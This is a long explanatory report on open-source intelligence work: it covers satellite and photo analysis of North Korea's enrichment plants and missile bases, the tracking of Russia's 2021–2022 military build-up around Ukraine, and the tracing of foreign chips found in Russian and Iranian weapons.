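On 13 September 2024 North Korean state media published five photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a centrifuge plant, without saying where it was. Lewis matched a large hall and a smaller annex in the pictures to satellite images of Kangson, as BusinessWorld's *Photos likely show undeclared North Korea uranium enrichment site, analysts say* reports. The annex was a useful clue because it was new. The IAEA had seen construction begin in February 2024, and the exterior was finished by early April.

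The agency's own position changed. In August 2024 it said only that Kangson "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon plant. In November its director general, Grossi, said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the photographs were consistent with Kangson's main building and new annex, and he called the site an undeclared enrichment facility.

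38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) said the plant in the September photographs was "almost certainly outside Yongbyon" but that its identification as Kangson remained in dispute. According to *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site*, Heinonen told Radio Free Asia that partitions visible during the annex's construction made it unsuitable for centrifuges and better suited to offices or storage. In January 2025, North Korea published pictures of another centrifuge plant. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA chief says North Korea continues uranium enrichment at two sites* (2025) reports that Grossi said these fitted the known plant at Yongbyon. This makes it harder to argue that the September pictures were also from there.

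Lewis's identification has held up, although no inspector has confirmed it. Propaganda photographs settled the argument for most analysts six years after he found the building. Satellite images then helped show where Kim was standing when they were taken.

Estimates of Kangson's capacity have changed since 2018, when an American intelligence source told The Diplomat that the plant's output was twice Yongbyon's. Lewis doubted that the size of the hall implied a significantly larger capacity. After studying the photographs, Lewis and Lair estimated in June 2025 that Kangson's main hall held 3,936 centrifuges, compared with 4,592 in the two halls that Yongbyon had in 2018. If both sites used similar machines, as Lewis and Lair assume, Kangson's capacity in 2018 was about 14 percent smaller than Yongbyon's.

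### A second plant at Yongbyon

Kangson also gave analysts a pattern to look for, much as the training ground at Jilantai had for the Chinese silos. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) dates the first sign of another new building at Yongbyon to an image from 9 December 2024. On 9 June 2025 Grossi said that the building's dimensions and features resembled Kangson's. He released no images, but Lewis and Lair had been watching a site that matched his description. Its central hall was about 95 meters long, close to the 93-meter halls already at Yongbyon and Kahuta.

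The building's similar shape did not prove that it had a similar use. Beyond Parallel, the Korea project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in 2025 that more information was needed to confirm the building's purpose. By April 2026 the center's analysts could see generators, fuel tanks and cooling units, according to Euronews (2026). Grossi expected a significant increase in enrichment capacity but said it was "not easy to calculate" without a visit.

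North Korea again supplied the missing interior view on 3 June 2026, when state media showed Kim at a new enrichment plant. Five days later, Grossi said the interior was consistent with the Yongbyon building (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*). An IAEA report dated 28 August identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with room for up to 28 cascades. The photographs indicate cascades on both floors, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, so Heinonen's rule against centrifuges upstairs seems not to hold in North Korea. The same IAEA report found signs that Kangson's annex had been operating since January 2026, which also counts against his view of it.

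Analysts agree on the number of cascades in the new plant but not on the number of centrifuges. Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) reports that the IAEA could not confirm how many machines each cascade contains, how well they perform or how much of the time they run. The higher of the two main estimates is exactly twice the lower.

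| Estimate for the new plant | Cascades | Centrifuges per cascade | Centrifuges in all | Weapons-grade uranium per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Lair, middle scenario, before the photographs | 28 | 164 | 4,592 | 85 kg |
| VERTIC, a research group on arms-control verification, after the photographs | 28 | 328 | 9,184 | about 160 kg |

The second row comes from Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. The figures may differ partly because the sources define a cascade differently. Hecker reported 2,000 centrifuges in 2010, in six cascades of about 330 each, while Lewis and Lair divide the same hall into 12 cascades of 164.

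Floor space somewhat supports the higher figure of 9,184 machines. Lewis and Lair had assumed a single floor of 2,280 square meters. If the second floor is equally large, each machine would have about 0.5 square meters, in line with the 0.5 to 0.7 they calculate for the older halls. With 4,592 machines, each would have about 1 square meter, an unusually loose arrangement for North Korea. But an expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) estimated about 4,600 even after seeing the photographs, so the number remains uncertain.

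The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms per weapon, so the two estimates for this one building amount to roughly three and six weapons a year. The two teams' estimates for the older plants are much closer. Lewis and Lair estimate a combined output of 232 kilograms a year, while VERTIC's national total of about 375 kilograms implies about 215. All these figures assume that the plants run at full capacity and make only weapons-grade material, but some of the capacity may go to reactor fuel.

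In November 2026 Grossi reported that North Korea had begun a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October. The Korea Times lists Kusong as a suspected third enrichment location, and 38 North acknowledges that there may be plants nobody has publicly identified. Satellite images cannot rule that out, since Kangson stood beside a main road for more than a decade before the public heard of it.

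### "Undeclared" missile bases

North Korea shelters many of its mobile missile launchers in tunnels, where satellites cannot see them. In November 2018 Joseph Bermudez, Victor Cha and Lisa Collins of the Center for Strategic and International Studies began a series called *Undeclared North Korea*. They said they had located 13 of an estimated 20 missile operating bases that North Korea had never declared. The first one they described in detail was Sakkanmol, a base for short-range missiles in the hills about 85 kilometers north of the border with South Korea. They used satellite images and interviews with defectors and officials to work out which missiles each base held.

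Later entries covered Sino-ri, a base for medium-range missiles, in 2019, and Hoejung-ni, near the Chinese border, in 2022. In August 2025 the center described Sinpung-dong, about 27 kilometers from China, and estimated that it housed six to nine nuclear-capable intercontinental missiles. Outsiders can easily check the location of such a base in other images, but they have to take the number of missiles largely on trust.

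The first report caused a political dispute over the word "undeclared". It appeared five months after Kim and Donald Trump met in Singapore, and the New York Times presented the bases as evidence of a "great deception". South Korea's presidential office objected that North Korea had never promised to close Sakkanmol and that no agreement required it to declare the base. The office added that South Korean and American intelligence already knew about the site, and Trump also said the story contained nothing new.

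South Korea was right that Kim had not promised to give up the missile bases. At Singapore, he had committed himself only to work toward "complete denuclearization", with no list of sites and no mention of short-range missiles. The main satellite image of Sakkanmol dated from March 2018, before the summit, so it could not have shown a breach of anything agreed there. But the term "undeclared" was accurate, and the UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that North Korea abandon its ballistic missile program. The bases were evidence that North Korea was defying the Security Council, which was already well known, but not that Kim had deceived Trump.

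### Following the arms to Russia

Moving weapons by sea exposes them to more observers than keeping them in a tunnel. In October 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a defense institute in Britain, published *The Orient Express*, a study of North Korean shipments to Russia for the war in Ukraine. The institute's analysts looked for Russian cargo ships whose tracking signals had gone silent, then searched for them in satellite images. They found the Angara and the Maria loading containers at the North Korean port of Rajin and unloading at Dunay, a military port in Russia's far east. Trains appeared to carry the cargo west to an ammunition depot at Tikhoretsk, where images showed new storage pits. A few days before the study came out, the White House had released its own images of the route and said that North Korea had sent more than 1,000 containers.

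In April 2025 the Open Source Centre, a British research group, and Reuters reported 64 voyages by four ships since August 2023, carrying nearly 16,000 containers. They estimated that the cargo included 4 to 6 million artillery shells, or an average of 250 to 375 per container. The evidence for the voyages is much stronger than the evidence for the shells, because analysts can measure a stack of containers from orbit but need railway papers, battlefield reports or intercepted messages to work out what is inside.

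### After the UN panel

The UN Panel of Experts, set up in 2009, could sometimes inspect physical evidence. Its monitors examined the wreckage of a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 and concluded that it was a North Korean Hwasong-11. Russia, the recipient of the weapons, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April.

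In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments created a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, said that Russian ships had carried as many as nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea in 2024. That is well above the Open Source Centre's estimate for a longer period, though it also includes rockets. The governments can draw on secret intelligence, so their figure may be more accurate, but outsiders cannot fully check it.

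The new team does not need Russia's consent to continue, but it has no UN mandate, and all its members already oppose the arms trade it investigates. The old panel included Russian and Chinese experts, who could delay or weaken its findings, but any finding they accepted was harder for Moscow or Beijing to dismiss as Western propaganda.

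## Russia's military build-up around Ukraine, 2021–2022

An invasion force has to travel, unlike a missile silo or centrifuge hall. Russia moves most of its heavy military equipment by rail, past stations and level crossings where anyone with a phone can film it. Moscow had restricted soldiers' use of phones, but civilians kept posting videos.

Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and backed separatists in Ukraine's eastern Donbas region ever since. Between March 2021 and February 2022 it moved much of its army to Ukraine's borders. Analysts outside government followed the movement almost from the start and could name many of the units, but they could not tell whether Vladimir Putin would order an attack.

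### A camp near Voronezh, spring 2021

In early April 2021 the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian online investigators, noticed that videos of military convoys clustered around Voronezh in southwestern Russia. Two digits on each trailer's number plate indicate a military district, which helped show where the equipment had come from. Code 50 is the local Western district, while 76 and 87 belong to districts in the Urals and Siberia. Much of the equipment had therefore traveled hundreds or thousands of kilometers.

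The team used Google Street View to work out that one TikTok video was filmed beside Maslovka, a station on the edge of the city. It then searched a Russian social network for keywords and found a local resident's photographs of tents and a field kitchen. Another resident complained in a comment under a news article that soldiers were felling trees with armored vehicles. The team couldn't tell where the photographs of the camp were taken, but inferred from the convoys' routes that the camp was at the Pogonovo training ground, south of the city. Investigators at Bellingcat, a research group that works from open sources, and at the New York Times then found the camp in satellite images. Planet's images showed new tents, and a sharper image from Maxar, another American company, showed hundreds of vehicles.

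Troops in Voronezh region were badly placed to defend the separatists, because the region borders land that the Ukrainian government held, not the separatist areas. The team called the deployment more offensive than defensive but did not conclude that an invasion was certain, since a government that only wanted to frighten Kyiv and Washington would also put its troops somewhere threatening.

That spring the threat receded. President Biden proposed a summit, Russia held large exercises and most of the units went home. But the equipment of the 41st Army, from Siberia, stayed near Voronezh, and artillery of the 58th Army stayed in Crimea, according to *How Russia is placing troops and equipment near the Ukraine border* (2021) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute.

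### Yelnya and the autumn build-up

From mid-October, analysts at Janes, a defense information company, saw videos of equipment leaving Voronezh. Cranny-Evans and Bullock, in *Force monitoring indicates developing situation on Ukrainian border*, said the movements fell outside the army's regular cycles, but did not think escalation was clearly imminent. The 41st Army's vehicles appeared at Yelnya, a town about 170 kilometers from Ukraine. A New York Times journalist published a satellite image of the camp on 1 November, and another image, published on 6 December, showed that it had grown. CSIS's *Russia's Gamble in Ukraine* later compared images of two compounds there and counted 24 percent more tanks, howitzers and other weapons at one and 25 percent more at the other.

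In November 2021 the Conflict Intelligence Team believed that the vehicles at Yelnya had no crews. Soldiers could join them quickly by air, but the equipment moved slowly, so its arrival gave an earlier warning than the arrival of troops.

Cloud often covers the region in late autumn, so analysts filled gaps in the optical imagery with free radar images, which show whether something metallic is standing in a field but are too coarse to identify it. Radar images showed that Pogonovo was empty by the end of October, then showed new reflections where the 41st Army's vehicles had stood. The team thought the reflections most likely came from vehicles of the 4th Tank Division, because a TikTok video from Maslovka had shown T-80U tanks, a type the division uses. In Crimea, the team found the Opuk training ground empty on 22 November, but DFRLab's radar images showed equipment there by 5 December.

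Russia was more careful in the autumn than it had been in the spring, when, according to Janes (2021), its trains traveled by day with minimal secrecy. DFRLab warned that its autumn findings were only a snapshot and that the full size of the force was difficult to gauge. The troop totals people quoted came from governments, such as Ukraine's November figure of over 92,000.

### One train, from video to unit

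On 19 November 2021 someone filmed a military train at Michurinsk-Voronezhsky station. The Conflict Intelligence Team worked out where it came from in *Ready for invasion*, a report published by The Insider.

The analysts began with the train's cargo of RKhM-6 vehicles, which test for chemical contamination, and a Solntsepek (TOS-1A), a rocket launcher that the Russian army classes as a heavy flamethrower. Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical protection troops operate both, which suggested that the equipment belonged to one of their units.

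Each Russian railcar has a number painted on its side. Anyone who can read the number in a video can look it up on GdeVagon, a commercial tracking service that gives the car's departure and destination stations (Euromaidan Press, 2021). This train was travelling from Ilyino to Maslovka, and GdeVagon listed its cargo as "explosive materials".

Konrad Muzyka of Rochan Consulting, a Polish firm that tracks military movements, connected the station to the 20th Nuclear, Biological and Chemical Protection Regiment, which is based 10 kilometers from Ilyino. The regiment belongs to the 1st Guards Tank Army, as does the 4th Tank Division, whose tanks had already reached Maslovka.

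On 21 November a photograph of a TOS-1A parked at Maslovka appeared online, and DFRLab matched it to the train in the earlier video. By 27 November Muzyka could see TOS-1A launchers in satellite images of Pogonovo.

The train's route is close to certain, but the regiment's identity is only probable. The rail record names a station but not the vehicles' owner, and another unit could have loaded there. The Conflict Intelligence Team wrote that the train "could be" carrying the regiment's vehicles, while DFRLab named the regiment without qualification. The final link between the station and the training ground is based on the type of launcher, since nobody matched markings on a particular vehicle.

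### Belarus, January 2022

In early January 2022, residents of Russia's far east reported unusually large numbers of military trains heading west. On 17 January, some of the equipment reached Belarus, Ukraine's northern neighbor. DFRLab's *Russian military equipment spotted in Belarus as tensions heighten with Ukraine* (2022) traced one train carrying rocket artillery from a depot near Lake Baikal to the Belarusian city of Gomel by matching videos filmed along the route.

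Such videos can be older than their upload dates suggest. DFRLab matched another train, filmed in Belarus on 17 January, to a TikTok video uploaded on 16 January that showed it in Ishim, Siberia, nearly 3,000 kilometers away. Even if the journey had taken two days, the train would have had to average more than 60 kilometers an hour without stopping, so the Siberian video was probably filmed before 16 January.

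Moscow and Minsk said that the equipment was there for a joint exercise in February. But DFRLab's *Russian equipment flows into Belarus* (2022) reports that the units in Gomel region were camping in open fields, "nowhere near known training areas". Soldiers were arriving too. A TikTok video of 24 January from Bryansk region, near the borders with Ukraine and Belarus, showed a train carrying vehicles under tarpaulins. According to UAWire's *Russia deploying airborne forces to Ukrainian borders*, the researcher Rob Lee identified 31 airborne fighting vehicles and 8 troop carriers from their shapes, enough for one battalion. The train also had passenger cars with room for more than 250 people.

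On 13 February Maxar photographed a battle group leaving Yelnya. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) found that while Yelnya and Voronezh emptied, camps were growing in the Russian regions along Ukraine's northeastern border, including one at Valuyki, 5 kilometers from Ukraine. Without the evidence of these camps, the Maxar image would have been consistent with a withdrawal.

### Testing the withdrawal

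On 14 February Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu announced that some troops had finished their exercises and would return to base. His ministry then published polished videos of tanks on trains. CNN's *Russia says its units are going home after exercises near Ukraine* (2022) describes many of the ways analysts tested the claim.

CNN geolocated one video to a training ground about 120 kilometers from the border. Some of the tanks were driving toward a railway station and others toward the training ground, so the video did not show that the unit was leaving. A Russian newspaper reported that the units leaving Crimea included parts of two divisions based at Rostov-on-Don and Belgorod. Both cities are a short drive from Ukraine, so returning home would bring these troops closer to it than they had been in Crimea.

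In a report translated by Euromaidan Press (2022), the Conflict Intelligence Team calculated that even if every unit in the videos had left, the withdrawal would have amounted to only three or four battalion tactical groups, self-contained forces each built around one battalion. That would have been around 3 percent of the roughly 125 groups that American sources estimated were near Ukraine.

Analysts also looked for movement away from Ukraine. In January and early February, people had posted dozens of videos of forces heading toward the country, with new ones nearly every day. There was no similar increase in videos of forces going back, and Muzyka saw trains still arriving.

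Christo Grozev of Bellingcat said on 15 February that a joint group including the Conflict Intelligence Team saw no evidence of a withdrawal. The team told CNN that it could "neither confirm nor deny" one, because it had seen vehicles loaded onto trains in Crimea but didn't yet know where they were going. The statements are compatible, but the second is more informative. There was also some reason to distrust Russia, which had announced a withdrawal the previous spring but left part of the force in place.

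By 20 February the Conflict Intelligence Team judged that the troops were ready for various kinds of attack. The next day the Kyiv Independent reported that the team had seen vehicles near the border moving under their own power instead of by train. The team took this to mean that they were moving into attack positions.

### The traffic jam outside Belgorod

On 22 February 2022, a student in Jeffrey Lewis's group in California found a Russian armored unit south of Belgorod in a radar image from Capella Space. The vehicles stood in columns just off the highway with no camp set up, so they looked ready to leave. White, also a student there, tracked down a TikTok video of the same unit on the road (White 2022, *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war*).

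The next afternoon another student, John Ford, opened Google Maps to see whether military activity was disturbing traffic. A little after 5 p.m. in California, the middle of the night in Ukraine, he saw a jam exactly where the unit had been. Google calculates traffic speeds from the movement of Android phones. In Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, Lewis said the phones almost certainly belonged to civilians held up by the column, not to soldiers. The jam crept toward the border and disappeared there. Lewis tweeted that someone was on the move.

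Sources disagree on whether the traffic jam appeared before or after Putin announced his "special military operation". White says the announcement came about an hour after the jam, whereas Vice puts it hours before. White's order of events is more credible because she was in the room. Lewis gave the time of the jam as 3:15 a.m., which fits White's account if he meant Ukrainian time, since Belgorod was an hour ahead.

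An accident or a roadblock could also have caused a traffic jam at that hour. The radar image made a military column by far the most likely cause, but Russian columns had been moving between camps for weeks without invading. Lewis's group also knew that this column had not made camp and was heading for the border, and it had months of warnings to draw on. The group's inference was well founded and correct, but it came about an hour before Putin's announcement, too late to be of much use as a warning.

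### Capability and intention

In mid-February, satellite images showed a new pontoon bridge over the Pripyat river in Belarus, about 6 kilometers from Ukraine. The bridge would shorten a drive to Kyiv, but CNN noted that earlier exercises in the area had also included pontoons. Most of the evidence was similarly ambiguous, because a force meant to look ready to invade needs nearly everything a real invasion force needs.

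Many experts expected a bluff or a limited attack. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed prominent forecasts from late 2021 until the invasion and found that most forecasters thought a full-scale invasion improbable. Driedger and Polianskii had thought so too. Forecasters usually argued that Russia would face a long occupation, severe sanctions and isolation, that these would threaten Putin's hold on power, and that he knew it. In December 2021, Kagan, Bugayova and colleagues, in *Putin's Likely Courses of Action in Ukraine*, took the threat seriously and discussed a reported Russian plan to conquer most of Ukraine, but forecast that Putin was "very unlikely" to carry it out.

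Others read the same deployments differently. In *Moscow’s Compellence Strategy*, published on 18 January, Lee (2022) thought a ground invasion likely. Lee also weighed the benefits and drawbacks of invading, but included the drawbacks of waiting, arguing that the Kremlin had come to see Ukraine as permanently hostile and increasingly well armed, so a war would do Russia less harm now than later. On 24 January, in *Putin’s Wager in Russia’s Standoff with the West*, Kofman (2022) called a large war "likely in the coming weeks".

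Forecasting websites put the chance of an invasion close to even. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* reports that the forecast on Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, was 44 percent on 31 January and 49 percent on 2 February. Manifold, a prediction market, was at 36 percent on 14 February and barely reached 50 percent before the war began.

In *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) found that 56 percent of 378 American scholars of international relations expected Russia to use force within a year, 20 percent did not, and 24 percent didn't know. The poll asked about any new use of force against Ukrainian troops or territory, so a scholar who expected only a small offensive in Donbas would have answered yes. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Driedger and Polianskii.

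Those who doubted that Russia would invade were right that a war would harm it badly. Driedger and Polianskii argue that they underestimated how much risk Putin would accept and how badly his government would misjudge the likely resistance and sanctions. As a sign of misjudgment, they cite Russia's failure to move large financial reserves out of Western institutions before the invasion. Satellite imagery could not show Putin's tolerance for risk, his government's misjudgments or where Russia held its reserves.

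Analysts could count tanks in satellite images, but could not see how well the crews would fight or how hard the Ukrainians would resist. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, but wrongly concluded that Putin, who he said was "not a fool", would not try. Many who did foresee the attack wrongly expected a quick Russian victory. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, describe this misjudgment of the two armies as far outside the range of normal error.

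Governments also disagreed about whether Russia would invade. Washington and London obtained detailed and accurate insight into the war plans, but other countries' intelligence services did not believe them, according to a Guardian inquiry based on interviews with more than 100 insiders (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2026). The French and German leaders both went to Moscow in February, still hoping to dissuade Putin. A month before the invasion, President Zelensky publicly told Ukrainians to calm down and not rush to stock up on food. On 22 February, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, telephoned the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, to say that the attack was about to happen. Borrell later admitted, "We did not believe that the war was coming" (Eckel, *How Did Everybody Get The Ukraine Invasion Predictions So Wrong?*).

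Some of this doubt came from memories of the false American and British claims before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Woolwich Observer's *Four years and counting in Ukraine* (2026) gives more weight to disbelief that Russia would do something so foolish. Better satellite images would not have removed either source of doubt.

### What Washington released

Western agencies published their conclusions partly to deter Russia and partly to strengthen Western resolve, according to Cohen and O'Brien. Open sources often showed where Russian forces were before officials did, but officials were almost the only source on Russian plans.

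| Point | Open evidence | Official statements |
|---|---|---|
| Forces at Yelnya | Satellite image published 1 November 2021 | Blinken expressed concern about the build-up on 10 November |
| Which units were where | Analysts had already seen several of the units moving | Ukrainian intelligence published a map later in November |
| A planned winter invasion | None | American and Ukrainian agencies, from November |
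| Staged incidents as a pretext | Checks of individual claims in February | Washington warned of them beforehand |
| The withdrawal claim | "No evidence" of it, 15 February | NATO rejected the claim on 16 February |
| The decision to attack | None before the movements of 24 February | Biden said he was "convinced", by 20 February |

The order of publication shows which official claims the public could check, but not who knew first, since American satellites had probably photographed Yelnya well before 1 November. The Conflict Intelligence Team compared the Ukrainian map with its own videos and rail records and found that units were heading to the locations shown on the map. Anyone who distrusted Ukrainian or American intelligence could follow that reasoning without relying on a secret source.

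The team's agreement with American claims was credible because it sometimes disputed them. When Bloomberg's American sources described a huge call-up of Russian reservists as preparation for an occupation, the team replied that the sources had probably misread a routine program for a new territorial defense force. But the team was not wholly independent of Washington, since the estimate of 125 battalion groups it used to check the withdrawal came from American sources.

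Official warnings in turn made the open evidence more persuasive by giving observers a reason to read an ambiguous deployment as preparation for an invasion. Richard Hanania, a commentator usually skeptical of American foreign policy, decided that US intelligence was probably right and, on 2 February 2022, put the chance of invasion at 65 percent. He later cited satellite images and the state of the negotiations as evidence that other skeptics had ignored. This is only one person's account, and the disbelief in European capitals shows that the effect was limited.

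### Warning and pretexts

The exposure did not deter Putin, but it helped governments prepare if they believed the warnings. The American, British and some other embassies left Kyiv in mid-February, and the CIA gave Ukraine's security service several anti-tank missiles as it left, as Nasha Niva recounts.

The exposure may also have undermined Russia's excuses for war. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had warned that Russia might stage an incident to justify an attack. When suspicious stories appeared in February, reporters and researchers were already watching for them. On 11 February the separatist leader in Donetsk claimed that a mass grave held more than 130 victims of Ukrainian aggression, and DFRLab pointed out that he had presented no evidence. The next day the Russian state broadcaster RT reported an explosion near Donetsk. The separatists' own spokesman said he had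 heard nothing, and RT's editor-in-chief later forwarded a message that called the story Ukrainian disinformation.

Other claims were harder to settle. International monitors recorded 38 explosions in the Donetsk region between 4 and 6 February, but nobody claimed responsibility. Open-source evidence could show that Russian media had no proof that Ukraine was to blame, but it could not identify who had fired.

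The exposure also did not stop allegations of Ukrainian aggression. The Centre for Information Resilience (2022), a British research group, counted more posts making such allegations between 14 and 21 February, as Kremlin rhetoric shifted toward claims of genocide in Donbas. Putin later justified the invasion as "denazification". RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* credits the intelligence agencies with giving warning but questions how effective their advance rebuttals were, and notes the risk that people would stop listening after repeated alarms.

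A rise in posts shows that Moscow was pushing a story harder, but not how many people believed it. Western governments did not accept the pretexts, and their sanctions were harsher than Moscow expected; Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said afterward that nobody could have predicted them. The advance warnings may have contributed to that response, but the invasion alone is enough to explain it. Columns of tanks driving toward Kyiv would have discredited a story about rescuing Donbas even without the warnings.

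## Western chips in the wreckage of Russian and Iranian weapons

Satellite images of a missile factory cannot show whose electronics go into the missiles. After February 2022 Russia fired thousands of missiles and drones at Ukraine, and some came down intact enough for investigators to take apart.

Outsiders rarely get such a look at an adversary's weapons. RUSI's *Can the Private Sector Help Cut Russia’s Silicon Lifeline?* lists earlier cases, such as a Soviet submarine raised from the seabed in the 1970s and a MiG-25 fighter that a defector flew to Japan, and notes that such findings rarely become public. Wreckage is not strictly an open source, because the Ukrainian authorities hold it and decide who may examine it. Once someone publishes a part's markings, others can check which company makes it, but they still have to trust the investigators about where it came from.

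### From wreckage to a trace request

Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons used in wars, has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written jointly with the group, reports that since the invasion the group's teams have documented well over 12,000 components from hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons.

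After Ukrainian forces recover wreckage, a field team examines it, sometimes within days. According to Conflict Armament Research's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023), the team reached one Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone, ten days after its recovery in April 2023. Investigators photograph each item, record where and when they saw it, and interview the people who have been keeping it. They need markings from inside the weapon and a known history for the object, so unlike the analysts who followed Russian trains on TikTok, they do not base findings on social media.

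Investigators then open the guidance units and computers and read the circuit boards. The maker's mark and part number on a chip identify the model. Many chips also have a date code, often four digits for the year and week, so a diode marked 2607 dates from the seventh week of 2026. A serial number would identify the individual part, but manufacturers mass-produce many of these parts without one, so investigators can often trace a part only to a production batch.

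The markings may be false or missing. Conflict Armament Research has found counterfeits, which it confirmed with the companies whose brands they carried. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5* reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia tries to conceal the markings on signal processors from the American company Texas Instruments and motion sensors from the Japanese company Murata. Moscow presumably thinks that investigators could use the markings against it.

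The last step is to ask the manufacturer which customer bought the part. Conflict Armament Research sent more than 1,500 of these trace requests between February 2022 and April 2025.

### A Japanese part in an Iranian drone

In 2023 investigators found a Japanese-made component in the wreckage of a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. The manufacturer confirmed that it was the same model as one UN experts had seen in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. With the manufacturer's help, Conflict Armament Research established that the components belonged to the same production batch, which had gone to a Hong Kong company in 2017. The supposed end user was an electronics firm in China.

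The Hong Kong company is now under sanctions, but it was not in 2017. No published evidence shows who passed the parts to Iran, or whether the Chinese firm ever received them. Still, parts from the same batch link drones from two wars to one buyer, which is much stronger evidence of a common supply route than a shared brand would be.

Investigators got slightly further with two components from North Korean missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine. A company in the European Union made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and legally exported both to a distributor in Hong Kong. The reported customers were three Chinese wholesalers. One had taken part in China-North Korea trade shows since at least 2009, and Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly visited it. Those ties make it an obvious suspect, but a different wholesaler was a customer for the components found in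 both March and September 2024. No published record shows how the components then reached North Korea. The wholesalers were also listed as end users, which should have been a warning, since wholesalers buy goods to resell.

Many other traces led to intermediaries in China or Hong Kong. Hayes reports that investigations of hundreds of supply chains, for parts from different manufacturers, led to the same few large distributors. Investigators usually need customs records or the distributor's cooperation to trace the goods any further.

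### "Silicon Lifeline" and the microwave-oven objection

In *Silicon Lifeline* (RUSI, August 2022), Byrne, Somerville and colleagues examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, communications equipment and electronic-warfare systems. Ukrainian forces had captured the systems or collected their remains. The researchers found at least 450 different foreign-made components. American companies apparently made 317 of them, or 70 percent, according to Euromaidan Press (*Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*, 2022). Dawn (*Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank*, 2022) puts the share at about two-thirds. Two American companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western components.

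The war made further laboratory work difficult, so Byrne and colleagues left X-ray checks for counterfeits to later studies. Instead, they compared the components with shipment records, customs declarations and Russian company records. These records can show that genuine chips of the same model were reaching Russia, but they cannot prove that a particular recovered chip is genuine.

Conflict Armament Research found much the same in its own inspections. By September 2022 it had identified 144 non-Russian manufacturers and more than 650 component models, according to its report *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022). Some weapons also shared electronics. Parts of the onboard computer in a Kh-101 cruise missile were identical to those in a Ka-52 helicopter, so a shortage of one foreign chip could delay production of both.

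Dawn reports that many of the components also go into household products such as microwave ovens, and that many cost only a few dollars. Russian companies could buy them online before the invasion. Only about a fifth of the 450 components, more than 80, had needed a US license for export to Russia since at least 2014.

In May 2022 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the Senate that Russia was stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts. Hayes reports that no evidence directly supports this. Buyers who can order chips for a few dollars each also have little reason to salvage them from appliances.

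The objection is a reasonable defense of companies that sold uncontrolled parts before the war. It is a weaker argument against restricting the parts now, because a missile can't work without its voltage regulator, even if the regulator wasn't designed for missiles. RUSI notes that civilian chips can sometimes replace military-grade ones, though they fail more often. Governments have since directed exporters' attention to ordinary parts through the Common High Priority List, which the G7 and the EU updated in February 2024. The list's 50 customs categories cover more than 90 percent of the components that Conflict Armament Research checked in three kinds of weapon.

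### What a date code can prove

A foreign chip in a Russian missile may have entered the country legally years before the war. The chip's date code can rule this out if it shows the chip was made later. An early date doesn't establish when the chip was exported, since a dealer might have kept it for years and sold it after sanctions began.

Most of the datable components found in Russian weapons in the first months of the war were made between 2014 and 2021. They showed that Russia had kept buying after the first Western sanctions, imposed in 2014 over Crimea and Donbas, but not that it could get around those imposed after the full-scale invasion. In March 2023 Conflict Armament Research found the first Russian weapons containing components made since the invasion.

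Investigators can date whole missiles too. Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) used the 13-digit production codes on two Kh-101s that hit Kyiv on 23 November 2022. One was made in October or November, and the other between July and September. The paper concluded that Russia had made both at most two months before the attack, but the older one was at least 54 days old and could have been almost five months old.

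Later finds better supported the claim. In November 2023 the organization examined seven more Kh-101s and calculated that Russia had fired three within two months of production and another three within three months. Sanctions had not stopped production. The organization also saw the short gap between production and firing as a sign of strain, since a country with plenty of missiles in storage would have less need to fire new ones so soon.

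The Shahed recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a voltage converter that a company based in China had made between 9 and 15 January. The converter went from the factory into an Iranian drone and then to Ukraine in no more than 103 days. This is good evidence of a fast supply line, but not of whether Western sanctions were working, because the part was Chinese.

Evidence from a Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024 is more favorable to sanctions. Russia assembled the missile between April and June that year. Of the components made in 2021, 29 percent were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those made in 2023 and 94 percent of those made in 2024. Russia may have switched to domestic parts, or it may have been using up foreign parts bought earlier. Both explanations suggest new foreign chips had become harder to obtain for this type of missile, though the figures come from a single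 missile.

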